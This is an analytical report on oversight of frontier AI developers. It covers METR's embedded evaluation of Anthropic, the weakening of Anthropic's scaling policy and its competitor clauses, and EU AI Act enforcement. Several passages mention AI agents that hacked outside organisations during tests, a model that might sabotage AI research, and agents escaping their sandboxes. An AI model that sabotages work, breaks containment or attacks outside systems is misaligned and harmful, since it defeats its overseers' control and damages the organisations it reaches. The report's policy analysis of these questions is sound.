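In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms that gave a METR team "employee-like access", and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides which facts fall into those categories.

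When METR set out its approach to risk assessment in October, it insisted on being able to tell readers about redactions. It may disclose that a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. METR relied on this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

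*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment in which a team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team, however, did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the review it could not veto, but nothing from the one it could. This is most likely because the team behind the review it could not veto had seen far more secrets. Deeper access makes a reviewer's judgment better informed, but it can also make that judgment harder for the public to check.

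For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

Even internally, METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames (METR, 2026). This protects the companies and makes them more willing to share information, but it leaves few colleagues who can catch a mistake.

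### Does a review without a veto change decisions?

An outside reviewer can publish a disagreement and tell readers that evidence is missing. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer cannot delay a release, order a countermeasure or reverse the finding that a model is below a threshold. The reviewer also cannot force Anthropic to continue the arrangement.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

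The financial ties are weaker. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts none from AI companies or employees of the leading ones, although the companies give it large amounts of free model use. Its conclusions in May and November also went against Anthropic's, so the social ties have not kept it from disagreeing in public. The objection about authority is much harder to answer.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, defends outside investigation on other grounds. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and the field has no agreed standards to audit against. Cotra instead wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that competitors could copy practices that work, independent scientists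 could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

This is a good reason to want investigators inside companies even if they have no veto. But the benefits depend on publication, and the redactions in November removed much of what outside scientists would have needed. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights.

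A review can influence a decision if it reaches someone who can change that decision. The trust could use a critical review when it appoints directors, and the board could question the chief executive about it. Customers and legislators can also react. All of this takes time, and METR gave its verdict on the February report in May, three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. At that pace, a review comes too late to prevent a mistake in the current decision, though it can improve the next one.

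Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners act for a public authority that can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

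## May a company do less because its competitors do?

A company that decides for itself whether a danger requires action may also consider what its competitors are doing. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its framework, largely because it could not count on other companies to make the same promise and keep it.

### What changed between versions 2.2 and 3.0

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, Anthropic promised publicly "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, where it recommends safeguards for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

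The detailed rules of version 2.2 were milder than the promise sounded. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic could first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Weak filters alone would not stop training, and Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

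Version 2.2 also included an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. The 2023 version was stricter. According to GovAI, it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

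Anthropic's promise always had conditions, but GovAI points out that the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. The new policy therefore doesn't require strong safeguards when nobody knows how careful competitors are, whereas the old one did.

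Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but withdrew its promise to secure more capable models against theft by states. It now only recommends that level of security.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's reasoning in version 3.0 runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk to the world depends on what all developers of advanced AI do.
2. If a careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".
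3. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. A company that stops alone can therefore leave the world less safe than if it had continued.

Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The claim that risk depends on all developers holds best for misuse. A terrorist who needs help with a weapon will use whichever model gives it, so one company's filters achieve little if a competitor offers the same help without them. The claim is weaker when the danger comes from a company's own model. If a model sabotages research inside Anthropic, another company's carelessness does not reduce the harm. This matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay concern models that can automate AI research, for which such sabotage is a central worry.

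The argument from competition is much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a short delay, because a longer halt sets the company back further. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for two is still ahead. During a pause under version 2.2, Anthropic could also have kept selling and studying its safer models. But a pause until the company could keep out the best-equipped states might last for years. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

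Nine months earlier, Anthropic had been more confident. In version 2.2, it called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", but when it announced version 3.0, it warned that the stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to those stronger safeguards but left most of them undefined, which may explain part of the difference.

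Anthropic's effect on the race is harder to judge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This assumes that competitors would move just as fast without Anthropic. But a leading company's releases show competitors what is possible and attract money to the field, so its presence probably speeds them up. Whether stopping would help depends on whether slowing competitors would outweigh losing a careful developer, and Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of either effect.

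Other companies might also follow a good example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, but a halt demands much more of a company than a framework does. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted others to act. Anthropic doubts its evidence would convince them. It could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. A halt based on such evidence might well persuade few competitors.

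Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its commitments. GovAI worries that others will weaken their own promises without adding the public reporting that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" two months after Anthropic's version 3.0 appeared, although the timing alone does not show that Anthropic influenced the change.

The argument also depends on a judgment that the competitors are careless. At present, the company that wants to continue makes that judgment, often without access to its competitors' unreleased models or security measures. Each company also has a commercial reason to think badly of the others.

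### How small additions become a large risk

A company that uses marginal-risk reasoning considers how much danger its model adds to the danger that other models already pose. Each company can conclude that its own model adds very little even when the total danger is unacceptable, as an invented example shows.

Suppose society will accept a 1% chance per year that AI causes a catastrophe. Five companies each run a model with an independent 0.4% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one model does so is

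1 − (1 − 0.004)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2%,

or twice the limit. If one company stops, the total falls only to about 1.6%. Each company can truthfully say that the world would still be over the limit without it. If all five halved their risk to 0.2%, the total would be just under 1%, but no company can bring that about alone.

The result is stranger when the models are substitutes. Suppose the 2% comes entirely from terrorists, who need only one capable model and don't care which. If one company withdraws its model, they use another and the risk stays at 2%. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, and so is the sum of all five, yet the risk would almost disappear if all five withdrew. The company that released first added the whole 2%, so it could not have claimed at the time that its model made no difference.

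Marginal risk is the right measure of what a company's own decision will change, but it cannot show that the total risk is acceptable. To establish that, somebody has to set a risk limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, guards against part of the problem. It defines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a dangerous ability still counts even if competitors' models have it too. The comparison with competitors comes later, when the company decides whether to go ahead.

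If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies continuing partly with a marginal argument, it must describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how this affected its conclusion. The report must also include the benefits of continuing and the steps Anthropic has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the invented example, Anthropic would have to admit publicly that the risk was too high, but it could still proceed with the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI doubts that such an admission would cause as much alarm as a pause.

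### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it at length. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, his main argument is that companies know too little about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely, so a commitment may later force them to do the wrong thing. GovAI describes another justification, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty. If Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop, so it had a strong reason to find that the model had not.

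This is probably the best argument for the change, because it would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. But dropping the promise did not remove the incentive. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons, and so probably avoided having to admit that its security fell short of its own recommendation, even though no halt was at stake. On the other hand, the company raised two of its risk estimates that August, which may have been easier because a higher estimate could no longer lead to a halt.

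Karnofsky also says the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. I.M.J. McInnis, one of the critics thezvi quotes, replies that political will depends partly on what the heads of AI companies say in public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued against a pause. GovAI argues more mildly that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

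GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They compare the change with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and later used the footnote, which would have rewarded it for claiming that its marginal risk was small. The analysts prefer an open admission that Anthropic would not stop alone. They were also less troubled than others by the loss of the promise, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it.

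The comparison leaves out some intermediate choices. Anthropic could have promised a delay of limited length, say three months, which would have capped its losses while keeping some penalty for a dangerous result. GovAI itself suggests less burdensome promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

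Some critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but still hold Anthropic responsible for it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the first version was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change. His answer can be read that way, but few people would have done so at the time.

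Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agrees. Thomas says the policy played some role in recruitment, and that the early text and many employees' statements showed poor judgment by making the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they were. But Thomas thinks the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

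Thomas also says that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely visible to staff in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the old commitment in its opening paragraph. The board had not yet approved a change, so the commitment was still company policy. But outsiders who relied on it that summer did not know that Anthropic was already considering whether to drop it.

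Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says that, as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive at a later date has gone back on its word "as soon as the bill comes due". If he is right, such promises do not constrain the companies that make them.

Yudkowsky's charge is too sweeping for the policy as a whole. Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections, which were expensive, and says the policy made it do so. It also announced the change before reaching the thresholds that would have required much stronger security, and even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, gives it credit for this. The charge largely holds, however, for the promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew that promise when it expected that keeping it might be very expensive, and before the promise had ever made it pause.

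The most serious objection is that every company can reason as Anthropic did, calling itself the careful one and pointing to a competitor that will not stop. That reasoning also gets no weaker as a company's models get more dangerous, because its competitors' models do too. Chris Painter of METR worries that without a fixed threshold that can halt development, danger may increase gradually and never produce a moment that sets off an alarm.

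### What Appendix A obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of its policy. They cover only models past the threshold for automated research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger them.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant", so Anthropic could reasonably decide that the duty never began if its nearest competitor is two months behind. If the competitor is a year behind, Anthropic might have to wait for much of that year, but it could then proceed even without that argument.

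If competitors have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does. This demanding promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. It may also not apply if one is secretive, because Anthropic needs evidence about every competitor.

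When competitors are close and at least one is careless, Appendix A requires no delay. This situation may well be the most likely one, and Anthropic gave it as its reason for the change. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to. Thezvi objects that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, whereas the old footnote applied only when another developer had crossed one or was about to. The objection is correct unless Anthropic's lead is large enough to trigger the first promise.

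Appendix A also covers individual safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it does not have to delay anything. GovAI welcomes this requirement because it encourages companies to compete on safety. The requirement does not address dangers for which no company has found an affordable safeguard.

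Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In that case it has no duty to delay, because each promise requires clear or strong evidence about competitors. Version 2.2 treated doubt about a model's abilities in the opposite way, requiring stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the model was safely below a threshold. Anthropic hopes competitors will reduce its uncertainty about them by demonstrating their safeguards, but they gain little by helping to trigger another company's promise.

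### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has a clause like Anthropic's old footnote. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach.

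| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "Extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | May lower its safeguards; must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
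| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, after confirming and announcing the change, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close competitors have strong safeguards | Must delay until its own protection is good enough |

OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's old footnote, because it depends on what a competitor has released and not on a forecast of what one is about to do. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's, but this minimum falls if the competitor's safeguards get worse. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully rise is a marginal-risk test, and in the example of the five interchangeable models, OpenAI would pass it even if it removed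 all its safeguards. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor would then be the only real limit.

A company can also build a comparison with competitors into a threshold. One of Meta's tests for a critical model is whether its release would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor already sells a model that gives the same help, Meta's model arguably no longer meets that test. Meta could then place the model below the critical level on that ground without announcing an exception. Competitors' models have less effect on Meta's test for high risk, because a model can substantially contribute to a catastrophe even if others would contribute as much.

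## What does European Union law require providers to do?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company's own policy can include an exception for when competitors are careless, but the Act's duties apply whatever other companies do. The Act describes these duties only briefly, and most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that providers may sign or decline.

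### The four duties in Article 55

The strictest duties concern general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power, and it explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It can change the threshold as technology advances.

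According to the European Commission, the rules cover any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A Chinese company with no published framework therefore has the same duties as OpenAI if it offers a model of this kind in the EU.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
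2. "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
3. track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

The second duty requires the provider to mitigate risk as well as assess it, but Article 55 does not specify how far the provider must reduce the risk. A company that cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% would have mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word. The article also does not specify which test results require action or which countermeasures to take, and it does not mention halting development.

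### From the framework to the risk decision

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) supplies much of what is missing. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises the measures in plain language.

A signatory first adopts a framework, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out when during development the provider will run quick tests, which tiers it sorts each risk into, and which countermeasures it plans for each tier. It also includes a forecast of when the provider's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

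Signatories must send the AI Office their unredacted framework, and every update to it, within five business days. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation. A signatory therefore can't silently replace the file, as Meta did in March 2025. Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss.

Each signatory must next identify risks. It must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This list probably explains why OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation even though its Preparedness Framework no longer does. The signatory must also look for other risks and write scenarios for each risk it identifies.

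The provider then analyses the risks by testing the model, studying past incidents, consulting experts and modelling how harm would occur. The tests must include open-ended ones that could reveal unexpected abilities, which most companies' own frameworks hardly address. The provider must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the estimate may be qualitative. The Code requires more risk modelling than most companies' frameworks do, but it does not require a numerical risk tolerance.

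The provider must describe and justify in its framework the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must judge each risk separately and all of them together, and must leave a safety margin.

### The rule for unacceptable risk

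Measure 4.2 of the Code contains the rule on whether to go ahead. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks from the model are acceptable. If they are not, or if they foreseeably soon won't be, it must do the following before proceeding:

- as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it;
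- apply further safety or security countermeasures;
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

A provider can restrict a model by changing its licence or limiting who may use it. It withdraws a model by ending supply, and recalls one by taking it back from people who already have it. A company that runs its model as a service can recall it by switching it off. If the company has published the weights, it can ask people to delete their copies but cannot ensure that they do.

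Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, providers may not continue development until the risk is acceptable. This rule is stricter than most of the companies' own. Anthropic, for example, signed the Code but promises in its own policy to delay development only in certain competitive situations.

The rule still relies on the provider to determine whether a risk is acceptable, as the Seoul commitments do. If the provider wrongly decides that a risk is acceptable, the list of required measures never applies. The provider also chooses which of the market restrictions is "necessary".

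Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a provider whose competitors are reckless, but the Code leaves some room for marginal-risk arguments. The Code concerns risks "stemming from the model", which a provider might read as only the risk that its model adds to what others already pose. In the earlier example of five interchangeable models, each company could then claim that its model adds no risk. The AI Office would have good reason to reject this reading, because the five models together would expose the Union to the kind of risk that the Act is meant to reduce.

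The Code accepts such a comparison outright in one place. A provider need not follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But as openly available models improve, the exemption covers more capable models, even if those open models are dangerous.

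### Countermeasures, reports and incidents

The Code requires countermeasures throughout a model's life and gives examples such as filtering training data, monitoring use, teaching the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. Providers choose which countermeasures to use, but those they choose must keep the risks acceptable. The Code thus turns Article 55's open-ended duty to mitigate into a duty for signatories to achieve a result that they themselves have defined.

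Providers must keep a model secure until they delete or publish its weights. They must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard leaves out employees who can obtain access to the weights, so a company with a similar standard would need to show the AI Office how it deals with these employees.

Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report on its risk assessment and countermeasures. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test a model before release, unless the model is similar in safety to an existing one or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, but the Office learns about the risks before most of the public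 can use it. By contrast, reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may not finish until months after a release.

The public sees much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "as necessary", and the AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential.

After release, the provider must monitor how people use the model and what harm results. It must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including some with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available to them. It may not take legal action against evaluators who act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Evaluators can normally publish their findings within 30 business days. They have more protection than METR had when Anthropic could veto one of its reviews, but the provider still chooses them, using criteria that it publishes.

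The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. If a model broke into a company's servers but did no lasting damage, the incident might therefore fall outside this definition, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting breaches.

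This uncertainty has already had consequences. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's later breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

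### Signatories and companies that stayed out

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as the signatories. Until it can rely on a European harmonised standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. These don't have to copy the Code's tiers or deadlines, but the Commission will probably use the Code as a benchmark, because it has no other document this detailed. The Commission could question Meta's framework because it never defines the "acceptable levels" of risk at which development may continue.

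A company that signs the Code can still face enforcement. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". But a signatory knows roughly what the AI Office expects, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A harmonised standard would offer stronger protection, because a provider that followed one would be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covered.

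### The separate rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on how a system is used rather than how capable its model is. A program that ranks job applicants may be high-risk even if it is technically simple. The company that sells the program must comply, even if another company supplied the model.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage the system's risks continuously, from design until the end of its use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and add any it discovers after the sale. It should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control those it can't remove, and give users the information they need. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set beforehand, and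 the remaining risk must be acceptable.

Under Article 20, a provider that considers, "or has reason to consider", that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and the organisations using the system. If the applicant-ranking program marked down older people because of faulty data, the provider could not wait for the next planned update to act.

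The words "has reason to consider" make Article 20 harder to evade than Measure 4.2. A provider can breach Article 20 by ignoring clear evidence, even if it never concluded that anything was wrong, whereas the duty to restrict a model under Measure 4.2 begins with the provider's own judgment of the risk. The requirements behind Article 20 are also firmer, because the Act lists what a high-risk system must have, such as logs and human oversight.

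Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The articles were originally due to apply from August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 for newly released models |
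| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce Article 55 |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 55 for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 20 for systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 9 and 20 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules generally do not apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. If such a system is meant for public authorities, the provider has until August 2030 to comply.

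### What the Commission can do

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and explanations. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have for such an evaluation. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so the provider cannot learn from them which tests the evaluators ran. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR roughly employee-level access in October 2026, whereas the Commission can order access and fine a company that refuses.

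Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request countermeasures from a provider when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a company that does not comply.

In an urgent case, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings. The implementing regulation lets it issue temporary orders, including one that keeps a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the closest thing to a public veto over a release. A company could challenge it, however, by arguing that the AI Act's chapter on enforcement against model providers does not mention temporary orders and that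 the Commission cannot create the power in a regulation about procedure.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine only providers that acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

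Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape the years that follow. Political pressure may also affect enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

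The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticised Anthropic for dropping its earlier commitments. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a secure whistleblower tool that people who work with providers can use to report suspected violations. Employees who doubt a company's risk assessment can therefore take their concerns to an authority that can examine the model.

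### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described requests about security,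 external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but did not name any companies. One question was whether providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

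Opening proceedings would not mean that the companies had broken the law. OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had the power to impose fines. Its duties under Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the company might argue that the Commission can't punish it for conduct that predates that power.

### Does the Act cover research before release?

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act does not apply to their tests. It excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for these purposes before release. In an interview with Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment a product goes on the market. Gori thinks lawyers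 have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this, because it names development as a source of the risks a provider must address. Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

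The Act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes from a simulated environment and reaches the open internet does not fit that definition well.

The Commission has a better argument if the tested model was a version of one already on sale. In its July 2025 guidelines, it treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, before and after release. On that view, a company cannot avoid Article 55 by describing its experiments with a new version as research. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the argument does not work for an entirely new model that nobody outside the company can use.

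The Act's wording seems to support the companies' position when a model is new, and the Commission's when it is a further version of one already released. The outcome of the two inquiries may therefore depend on which models were involved. The Code is a way to show compliance with Article 55 and cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes, so it doesn't settle the question.

If the companies are right, the EU can stop a release but has little power over what happens before it. The commitment in Measure 4.2 not to develop a model with unacceptable risks would be hard to enforce for a new model until its release. A company could also use a dangerous model internally for months. The Commission might argue that such a model is effectively on the market because its internal use is essential to products the company sells, but no court has ruled on that argument.

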